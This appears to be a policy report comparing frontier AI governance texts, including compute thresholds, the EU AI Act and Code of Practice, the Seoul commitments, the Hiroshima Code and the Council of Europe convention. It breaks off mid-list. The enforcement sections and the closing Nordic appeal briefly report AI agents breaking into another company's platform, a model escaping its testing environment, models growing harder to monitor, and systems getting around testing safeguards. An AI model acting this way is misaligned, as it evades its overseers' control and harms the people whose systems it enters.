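# What an International Minimum Standard for Frontier AI Developers Could Contain

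## What an international minimum standard is and which developers it would bind

An international minimum standard for frontier AI developers would be a set of duties that every participating jurisdiction requires of the firms building the most capable AI models. Each jurisdiction could require more. No such standard exists yet, but governments have passed a few laws, companies have signed voluntary codes, and researchers have proposed several ways of linking them. In all of these texts, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability, such as those OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell. The candidate duties include publishing how the firm tests for severe risks, letting a government test a model before release, accepting outside audits, reporting accidents, and guarding the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and that let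 anyone with a copy run it).

### What a floor is

People who work on the subject often call a minimum standard a floor, and the idea is already familiar within individual countries. In the United States, the advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the federal government to hold large developers' published safety frameworks to minimum standards. In a safety framework, a developer states which severe risks it tests for, at what level it acts, and what it then does.

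Suppose the international minimum standard required developers to report a serious accident to the government within 15 days. A participating country could shorten the deadline to three days but could not extend it to 30. Under full harmonisation, every country would have to use 15 days. Under mutual recognition, countries would keep different rules, and each would accept compliance with another's rule as sufficient. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, contains a small domestic version of mutual recognition. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state may designate a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as its own, and a developer that meets the federal rule then counts as meeting California's.

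A ban dictates the outcome no matter how careful the developer is, and some treaty proposals include one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a proposal that would prohibit training any model with more than 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, and the total used in training measures a model's training compute.) A minimum standard could include a prohibition or two, but most of the duties under discussion are process duties, which require the developer to assess, document, test or report but don't dictate the result.

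Companies mostly ask for harmonisation. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter", according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). A minimum standard would not harmonise the rules, because countries could still set different, stricter ones, and a firm selling worldwide would still have to keep track of the strictest.

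A minimum standard addresses competition. A firm that spends months on safety testing fears losing ground to one that does not, and a state that requires the testing fears losing the firm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes a race among states and developers that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British regulation, raises the worry that the UK's market is small enough for developers to leave. OpenAI, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will push development towards places with little oversight. If every serious competitor accepts the same minimum, none loses ground by doing so. This argument assumes that the duties are burdensome enough to affect competition, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* doubts, and that the main rivals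 all join. If the standard leaves out one leading country, the fear of losing ground to rivals there remains.

### What follows from a breach

Statutes, treaties, voluntary commitments and technical standards could all carry these duties. They differ most in what happens to a developer that ignores them.

A public authority can use legal powers against a developer that breaks a statute. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market under the EU's AI Act and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $10 billion in sales, the maximum fine is $300 million. US state penalties are much smaller. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and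 $3 million for each later one.

A treaty binds states, not developers. A government can breach it by failing to pass or enforce the law the treaty calls for, and the consequences are usually diplomatic unless the treaty provides others. To bind developers, a minimum standard set by treaty would therefore still need a statute, or something like one, in each country that joined.

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces no legal penalty and mostly risks its reputation. But a statute can attach legal consequences to a voluntary commitment. Under SB 53, a large developer largely decides what goes into its own safety framework, but faces a penalty if it fails to comply with it. The EU Code of Practice carries weight because signing it is one way a company can show that it complies with the AI Act.

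Technical standards are detailed specifications, usually written by industry experts, for tasks such as running a certain test or securing a certain kind of server. Ignoring one has no consequences until a law, a regulator or a large customer requires it. A Brookings commentary gives two examples of enforced standards from finance. Countries that fell short of the Financial Action Task Force's money-laundering standards faced blacklisting in the financial markets, and national regulators made banks follow the Basel III capital requirements. According to the commentary, an AI standard without comparable enforcement would effectively be optional.

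### Which developers the laws cover

Most existing laws identify frontier developers by training compute, which is a crude but practical measure. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, developers can estimate the figure before training begins, and outsiders can monitor the chips' concentrated supply chain. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers treat compute as an "initial filter" for finding models that deserve a closer look.

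The EU sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Under the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model above the threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model "with systemic risk" and brings heavier duties. A provider may argue that its model lacks such capabilities despite the compute, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Publishing the weights for anyone to download does not exempt a model in this class.

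California, New York and Illinois set their compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and add a revenue test. Any firm that trains a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The Illinois act takes effect the same day, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that its framework and audit duties do not apply until 2028.

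The revenue test determines which frontier developers can be fined, as well as how much paperwork they must file. Under AGORA's text of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, smaller frontier developers must still produce a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but both statutes impose civil penalties only on large frontier developers.

Legislators added the revenue threshold to exempt small companies, but it also exempts a laboratory that relies on investors or government funding rather than sales, however capable its model. This may matter little in California, where the leading firms have large sales. It would matter more in an international standard, because a state laboratory might have no revenue.

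South Korea's criteria combine compute with capability and social impact, with a reference point near 10^26 FLOP, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). Most treaty proposals set lower thresholds than any of these laws. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10^21 FLOP, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10^25 FLOP, by the campaign group PauseAI, a ten-thousandfold difference among people with broadly the same aims.

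The tenfold gap between the EU and US state compute thresholds changes how many models are in scope. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Both numbers are probably too low, since Epoch can list only models whose compute it can estimate, and developers often don't disclose it.

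### A worked example

Take a firm with $200 million in annual revenue that has trained a model using 3 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it to customers in Europe, the United States and South Korea.

The model's training compute is three times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under the rules described in the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, the firm must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue in the same notice that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the firm must evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher.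 For this firm it would be €15 million, because 3% of its revenue is only $6 million. As a share of revenue, that €15 million is more than double what a very large company would risk.

The firm has no obligations under the frontier statutes in California, New York and Illinois, whatever its revenue, because its model used less than a third of the compute that would make it a frontier model. The model's compute is also below South Korea's reference point, though compute is not the only criterion there. Of these five jurisdictions, only the EU clearly regulates the firm as a frontier developer.

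Small changes to the facts would change which rules apply. If the firm kept training the model until the total passed 10^26 FLOP, it would become a frontier developer in California, because SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward) along with the original run. With $200 million in revenue, it would still not be a large frontier developer. If it withdrew the product from Europe and used the model only in-house, it might escape the EU rules, but Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming so. The Commission's guidelines treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example where the model is essential to a service the firm provides to others. A second company that modified the model would take on a provider's duties under those guidelines only if the modification used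 more than a third of the original compute, which here means more than 10^25 FLOP.

The case also shows that an international minimum standard would be easiest to agree on with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because the EU could keep its own stricter rules and the US states would not have to change theirs. At 10^25 FLOP, the states would have to extend their laws to firms they do not yet cover, including this one.

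### Why a fixed compute line drifts

A compute threshold becomes less meaningful as training methods improve, because developers can reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years and less than 10^25 in a little over three. A model that legislators meant to cover would then fall below both the American and European thresholds.

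A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, even while it misses dangerous ones. As chips improve and budgets grow, models that are nowhere near the frontier cross it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

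One reason Governor Gavin Newsom gave for vetoing SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, in 2024 was that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. New York's legislators tried to address this problem in an earlier version of their act by also covering models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. CSIS points out that a small, powerful model built by another method would still have escaped the act. The final text dropped the reference to distillation.

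The laws provide for revision, some more strongly than others. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In California, the Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can change the definitions. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, think revision may be needed as often as every couple of months. A treaty that needed every party's consent to each change could hardly be revised that often. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the threshold.

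A standard could combine a compute threshold with tests of capability. GCSP describes a proposal for a band of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, combined with demonstrated capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art and reviewed as algorithms improve. Someone would have to judge those capabilities, and tests of dangerous ability are still unreliable. A small change in the wording of a prompt can shift the results considerably. In the EU, the Commission can make the judgement, but no international body has a comparable power to designate a model. States that distrust each other may well prefer a flawed numerical threshold to relying on even a good judge.

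### When a duty counts as agreed

Governments and companies often announce agreement on frontier AI, which can mean anything from a shared law to a general attitude. Three questions can be used to tell these kinds of agreement apart.

The first question is whether the duty appears in binding law, a voluntary text or only a proposal. A law that has passed but does not yet apply is formally binding, but no one has yet been able to see how it works in practice.

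The next question is which jurisdictions have adopted it, though a simple count can overstate its support. The definitions in the California and New York statutes match almost word for word, so the two laws are closer to one opinion than to two. CSIS attributes much of the similarity between European and American texts to the same companies, researchers and civil society groups taking part in both, and notes that participants from the Global South were absent. Similar texts are weaker evidence of wide support when they share an origin than when different people arrived at them separately.

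The last test is whether the duty is specific enough that an outsider could point to a fact showing that a developer had broken it. A duty to report within 72 hours meets this test, but a promise to manage risks responsibly does not. Many duties fall between these because they require something definite, such as publishing a document, but leave its content open. An analysis by the California State Assembly observed that the SB 53 bill set no particular standard for what developers disclose, but required them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A large developer that publishes nothing breaks such a rule, while one that publishes a weak framework and follows it may not.

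## The Hiroshima Code, the Seoul commitments and the EU Code of Practice compared

Three texts come up repeatedly in discussions of a common standard: the G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct (2023), the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit (2024) and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Signing is voluntary for all three, but they differ greatly in how much a company commits to and in whether a failure to comply would be detected.

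### The Hiroshima Code

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, wrote the Hiroshima Code under Japan's presidency. The G7 leaders welcomed it in a 2023 statement, and on 1 December that year their digital ministers endorsed the wider policy package that contains it. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe the package as the first of its kind that the G7's leaders had agreed on.

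The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* lists eleven actions for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", a group it does not define by compute or any other criterion. Six resemble the duties in later frontier AI laws: developers should test for risks and reduce them, watch for misuse after release, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, adopt and disclose risk-management policies, and secure their systems, including the weights. The other five cover labelling AI-generated content, funding safety research, working on problems such as climate change and global health, developing technical standards, and protecting personal data and copyright.

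The Hiroshima Code is voluntary guidance that qualifies almost every action with "should" or "as appropriate", and governments may implement the actions in their own ways. An outsider would therefore struggle to show that a developer had broken the Code, which is a serious weakness in a candidate for a minimum standard.

The G7 chose public reporting instead of enforcement. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), the G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to find ways of monitoring voluntary use of the Code. The OECD launched the resulting questionnaire in February 2025. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the topics it covers as risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety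 research and the advancement of human and global interests. Any organisation can fill it in, and the OECD publishes the answers.

Nineteen organisations had reported by April 2025, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and the first round eventually produced 25 reports. In May 2026 the OECD introduced a simpler second version, partly to attract smaller firms. At the launch, the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 35 more reports, for a total of 60, but none of the new ones came from Amazon or Mistral.

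Those 60 reports come from about 44 organisations, since 16 of them reported in both rounds. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google have taken part, but most of the others do not build frontier models. The others include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and a preparatory school in South Korea. Japanese firms filed nine of the first 25 reports, and French firms filed ten of the next 35, after a launch in Paris under a French presidency. No organisation from China, the Gulf, Britain or Italy has reported, although Britain and Italy belong to the G7.

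The OECD has analysed only the first round so far. According to its press release, reposted in EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, many organisations are developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI-assisted tools. This is weak evidence that the Code works, because the organisations chose to take part and wrote their own answers, which the OECD does not review or verify before publication. The OECD warns that being listed does not certify compliance with the Code. The reports may still be useful for comparing what companies claim to do. A second analysis, of reports submitted by 1 September 2026, is due, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

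### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a shorter and more pointed text. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined later. CSIS puts the total at 20 and suggests that the text's light touch reflects negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

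The full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) groups eight commitments under three outcomes. The first five concern managing risk, the sixth concerns accountability inside the company, and the last two concern transparency to outsiders. In substance, each company agreed to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training;
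2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and monitor how close its models come to them;
3. explain how its safeguards will keep risks below those thresholds;
4. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying the model at all;
5. keep improving its ability to do all of this;
6. assign roles, responsibilities and resources inside the company for meeting the first five commitments;
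7. be open with the public about how it carries them out, except where disclosure would increase risk or give away too much sensitive commercial information;
8. explain what part, if any, governments, academics and other outsiders play in assessing its risks.

The fourth Seoul commitment, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot sufficiently reduce, is the strongest of the eight. The UK government emphasised at the time that companies from China and the UAE had also agreed to it. But each company sets its own risk thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed one. The government of the country where a company has its headquarters may contribute to the thresholds. Zhipu would therefore consult the Chinese government and Anthropic the US government, and nothing requires their thresholds to match.

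The commitments have no legal force, and neither government set up a body to check them. A signatory may even change its approach later, provided that it explains the change publicly. They do contain one promise that anyone could check on a fixed date, which was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. (The section on published frameworks looks at how many companies did.)

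### The EU Code of Practice

The EU Code is the only one of the three texts tied directly to a statute. Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Article 55 adds heavier duties on evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity for providers of models with systemic risk. Legislators worded these duties broadly and left the detail to a code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code's transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55.

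Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, according to the World Internet Conference (2025). Nearly 1,000 participants took part in the process, according to Hill (2025) in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, later confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act.

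The safety and security chapter has ten commitments, and most of them describe one repeated procedure. In the version on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, a signatory first writes a framework for judging whether a risk is acceptable. Before putting a model on the market, it identifies the model's systemic risks, tests for them, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with its own criteria, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and repeat the process, and it may not proceed until the risk is acceptable. It then sends a report with its reasoning and test results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For its most capable models, it normally has to update the report at least every six months.

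Under the EU Code, the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as it does under the Seoul commitments. But under the Code, a regulator with legal powers also sees the company's unredacted framework and can ask questions about it.

Twenty-six companies initially signed the EU Code of Practice, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission has since listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI is a separate case because it signed only the safety and security chapter. Many of the other signatories are small European firms, to which that chapter may never apply. Meta announced before the first list appeared that it would not sign, and no Chinese company is on the list. A provider that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act and show the European Commission by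 other means that it does, which will probably require more explanation.

Nine of the 16 original Seoul companies have signed at least the EU Code's safety chapter. The seven that have not are Meta, Inflection AI and all five of the Chinese, Emirati and South Korean signatories. Only six companies have signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code and filed a Hiroshima report: the American companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Canadian company Cohere. The absence of Asian and Gulf companies from the EU Code is weak evidence about which duties they would accept elsewhere. They may have stayed out because its duties are heavier, but they may also have seen little reason to sign a compliance tool for a European law if they sell little in Europe.

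### Enforcement since August 2026

The Code had no enforcer for its first year. Hill explains that the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, but must wait until August 2027 to use them on models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists fines, limits on market access, and powers to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a provider to reduce a risk.

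The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Dozens of companies received them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models. The requests came weeks after a series of security incidents at leading laboratories, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

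The Commission's tone then hardened. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. This was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

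Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the EU AI Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment, since the Act's duties apply mainly to models on the market. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice also commit to managing risks during development. But the Commission's power to fine comes from the Act, so that commitment may not help much if the Act does not apply.

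Staffing is another limit. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission set up an enforcement team of 38 in July. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter had supported a safety unit of 100, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. These figures may not all count the same kinds of jobs, but even allowing for that, the shortfall looks large.

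In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests by using the rest of the Commission's powers, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. So even under the strictest of the three texts, checking has so far consisted mostly of asking companies questions. Unlike the OECD, however, the AI Office can demand access to the model if it doubts the answers.

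### What each text asks for

The table below compares the three texts on nine elements. All three are voluntary, so "required" means that a company commits to the measure by signing. "Encouraged" means that the text uses "should", gives the measure as an example or best practice, or lets the company decide when it is appropriate.

| Element | Hiroshima Code (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU Code, safety and security chapter (2025) |
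|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Encouraged, as general risk-management policies | Required | Required |
| Publication | Encouraged | Required, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets | Required, but only in summary and where necessary |
| Risk assessment | Encouraged | Required | Required |
| Mitigation | Encouraged | Required | Required |
| Outside evaluation | Encouraged | Encouraged | Required, with two exceptions |
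| Incident reporting | Encouraged | Absent | Required |
| Weight security | Encouraged | Encouraged | Required, unless a more capable model is free to download |
| Whistleblowing | Absent | Absent | Encouraged |
| Risk thresholds | Absent | Required | Required |

The Seoul cells for external red-teaming (testing by outsiders who try to make a model misbehave) and protection of unreleased weights are judgement calls. In the preamble, the companies "affirm their commitment" to a list of best practices that includes both, so a generous reader could call them required. The eight numbered commitments are weaker, since under them a company need only consider outside results "as appropriate", and weight security is just one example of a safeguard.

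The Hiroshima column has no "required" cells because of how the Code is worded, not because it covers few topics. The Code includes incident reporting, which the Seoul text omits, but it lacks the Seoul text's risk thresholds. Without a threshold, a company has no stated point at which it must stop. The two texts were written only months apart, so they probably differ more because of their purposes than their dates. The G7 wanted a broad code for responsible AI, while the British and Korean governments wanted a narrow one for severe risks.

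The Seoul commitments go further than the EU Code on publication. A signatory to the Code shows its full framework to the regulator and may publish only a summary. This is probably better for a government, which sees material that a company would never publish. Researchers and journalists in other countries get less, and so do governments outside the EU, unless the Commission shares what it learns. Whistleblowers in the EU have more protection than the table's whistleblowing row shows, because a separate EU directive already covers people who report breaches of the law.

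### The CSIS comparison of nine frameworks

Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta made a broader comparison of nine frameworks in an August 2026 study for CSIS. Six were bills from American states: California's SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and bills pending in Michigan and Massachusetts. The other three were the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency framework that Anthropic had proposed to legislators.

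They found four measures in all nine: developers write a safety framework, publish it (often with parts removed), assess their models' dangerous capabilities, and take steps to reduce the risks. In the table, these are also the four measures that the Seoul and EU texts both require and the Hiroshima Code encourages. Security measures were in all but Anthropic's proposal. Whistleblower protection was missing from the Seoul commitments and the final RAISE Act. Incident reporting was common, but the deadlines differed.

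According to CSIS, the frameworks converge on how to govern a model but diverge on what to govern. They differ on which companies have duties, how large a model must be to count, which dangers are covered, and what qualifies as a disaster. SB 1047 would have extended duties to the operators of computing clusters, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only developers. The American bills all cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and most add loss of control over the model itself. The EU Code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The American bills set the threshold for a disaster at dozens of deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, whereas in the EU a single death can count as a serious incident.

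The second half of this finding is the bigger problem for an international standard. Two governments could both require a "risk assessment", but one might expect it to cover bioweapons while the other expects it to also cover manipulation and civil rights. A minimum standard would need a common list of risks for the four shared measures to place the same duty on developers.

CSIS calls the four measures an "emerging global baseline", but its sample does not really support the word "global". The sample leaves out the Hiroshima Code and every Asian law, including those of China, South Korea and Japan. Seven of the nine texts come from the United States, counting Anthropic's proposal, and only three of those seven have become law. The Hiroshima Code contains all four measures in some form, so including it would not have overturned the result, but it would have shown that a text backed by seven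 governments only recommends them.

The study attributes the similarity to the same people and companies having shaped all the texts. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, publicly supported SB 1047 and, shortly after the governor vetoed it, began chairing the EU Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the report that California commissioned after the veto. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI commented on almost all the texts, and some of the civil society groups active on both sides of the Atlantic shared funders. Caroli and Mehta reject the idea that Europe simply exported its rules, tracing the compute threshold in most of the American bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which European negotiators also used as a benchmark.

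Shared authorship does not make the four measures wrong, since people who worked on several texts may have carried over what they had found sensible. But the bills also became weaker as they moved through the legislatures. The RAISE Act lost a duty to use outside evaluators, its whistleblower protections and a ban on deploying models that carry too much risk. CSIS thinks the final version of SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", with other states moving towards it once it became the benchmark. Bills close to existing industry practice passed, and the most demanding ones failed. The four measures therefore reflect what leading companies would tolerate in law at least as much as what governments independently judged necessary. Of the nine texts, Chinese and Gulf companies signed only the Seoul commitments.

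## The Council of Europe convention and the leaders' declarations of 2026

An international minimum standard would need the agreement of many more governments than wrote the Hiroshima Code or the Seoul commitments, and each additional government can ask for changes. Two recent cases give some idea of how duties change during such negotiations. One is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty whose drafts can be compared with the final text. The other is a pair of political declarations issued seven weeks apart in autumn 2026, the first by governments alone and the second by governments and companies together.

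### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the first binding treaty on AI. Negotiators finished the text in March 2024, ministers adopted it on 17 May, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The EU also took part in the talks, as did 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and several Latin American countries. China, India and the African states did not take part.

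The Convention covers AI in general and has neither a compute threshold nor a category for frontier models. It is relevant here because its negotiators had to choose between strong duties and a long list of parties, as would anyone drafting a minimum standard. From early 2023 they did most of the drafting in private. Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for this because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to outsiders, including the civil society groups that had followed the earlier work. Much of what is known about who wanted what therefore comes from leaks.

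The biggest dispute was over private companies. The January 2023 draft applied to AI systems whether a public body or a company was responsible for them. The United States wanted the treaty to cover public bodies and let each state decide whether to extend it to companies. According to Euractiv, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan supported this, while the European Commission resisted. The United States probably took this position because it had no general federal AI law for companies and little prospect of passing one, so it would have been promising something it could not deliver. The EU had just agreed an AI Act that regulates companies, so it lost nothing by asking others to do the same.

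Article 3 of the final text is a compromise. A state must apply the Convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the Convention's purpose, and must file a declaration explaining how. It can either apply the Convention's principles and obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures". It may amend the declaration at any time.

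Suppose two parties to the Convention each have a frontier developer. The first passes a statute that requires risk assessments and fines firms that skip them. The second declares that its consumer protection law and some voluntary commitments are its appropriate measures. On paper, both have complied with Article 3. To show that the second was in breach, a critic would have to argue that its measures do not fit the Convention's purpose, which is more a matter of opinion than of fact.

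### Exclusions, bans and follow-up

The exclusion for national defence was never really open to negotiation, because the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 puts defence outside the organisation's remit. The final text treats national security separately from defence, and a state need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The EU had little reason to oppose this because its own AI Act exempts national security, which the EU treaties leave to the member states. The Europeans and the Americans therefore wanted much the same thing here, and no major government supported the civil society groups that objected.

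The Convention also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion is less noticed but may matter more for frontier developers, because many of the duties proposed for them apply before release, when a firm trains a model, tests it and uses it in-house. If a model broke out of a test and into another company's servers, a lawyer could argue that the Convention covered the test. But a developer that only tested its model badly would probably be outside the Convention until release.

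Article 16 of the Convention lists testing before release among the measures that a state's risk management rules must include, but only "where appropriate".

The clause on bans became weaker during the talks. Drafts from 2023 would have required each party to set up a mechanism for banning or suspending uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The final Article 16 only requires each party to "assess the need" for a ban, a moratorium or some other measure, so a government can comply by considering the question and deciding to ban nothing. Each party also judges for itself which uses are incompatible.

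The convention relies mainly on reports to monitor compliance. Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public authorities and companies. The Conference can discuss the reports and make recommendations. Each party must also have at least one independent domestic oversight body. The convention creates no international inspector, penalties or new court, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

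The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned in March 2024 that the treaty's provisions were so general and declarative that countries would apply them differently. It also regretted that the negotiators had not agreed to prohibit any uses of AI.

### Whether the softer text bought signatures

Defenders of the Convention reply that a stricter text would have had fewer signatories. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the EU signed on the first day. Canada and Japan followed on 11 February 2025 and Switzerland on 27 March 2025. All five countries that Euractiv had named as wanting a carve-out for companies signed, and it's hard to believe the United States would have signed the January 2023 draft.

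A state must ratify the Convention, not just sign it, to be bound by its duties, and none had ratified by the spring of 2025. The Convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The Council's Treaty Office keeps the current count under treaty number 225. The United States signed in the last months of the Biden administration, and the Trump administration was much less supportive of international rules on AI. The concession on companies may therefore have secured a US signature that never becomes an obligation, while the weaker clause stays in the treaty for everyone else.

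The defenders still have a point about the longer term, because a framework convention is meant to be a starting point to which parties can add more precise protocols. Once the Convention is in force, the Council of Europe can also invite states that took no part in the talks to join, if all existing parties agree. But a government looking for a ready-made minimum standard for frontier developers would find very few duties in the Convention that a developer could be shown to have broken.

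### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finland's president Alexander Stubb published a one-page appeal. The text, given in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), mentions recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. The leaders then make three requests:

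1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
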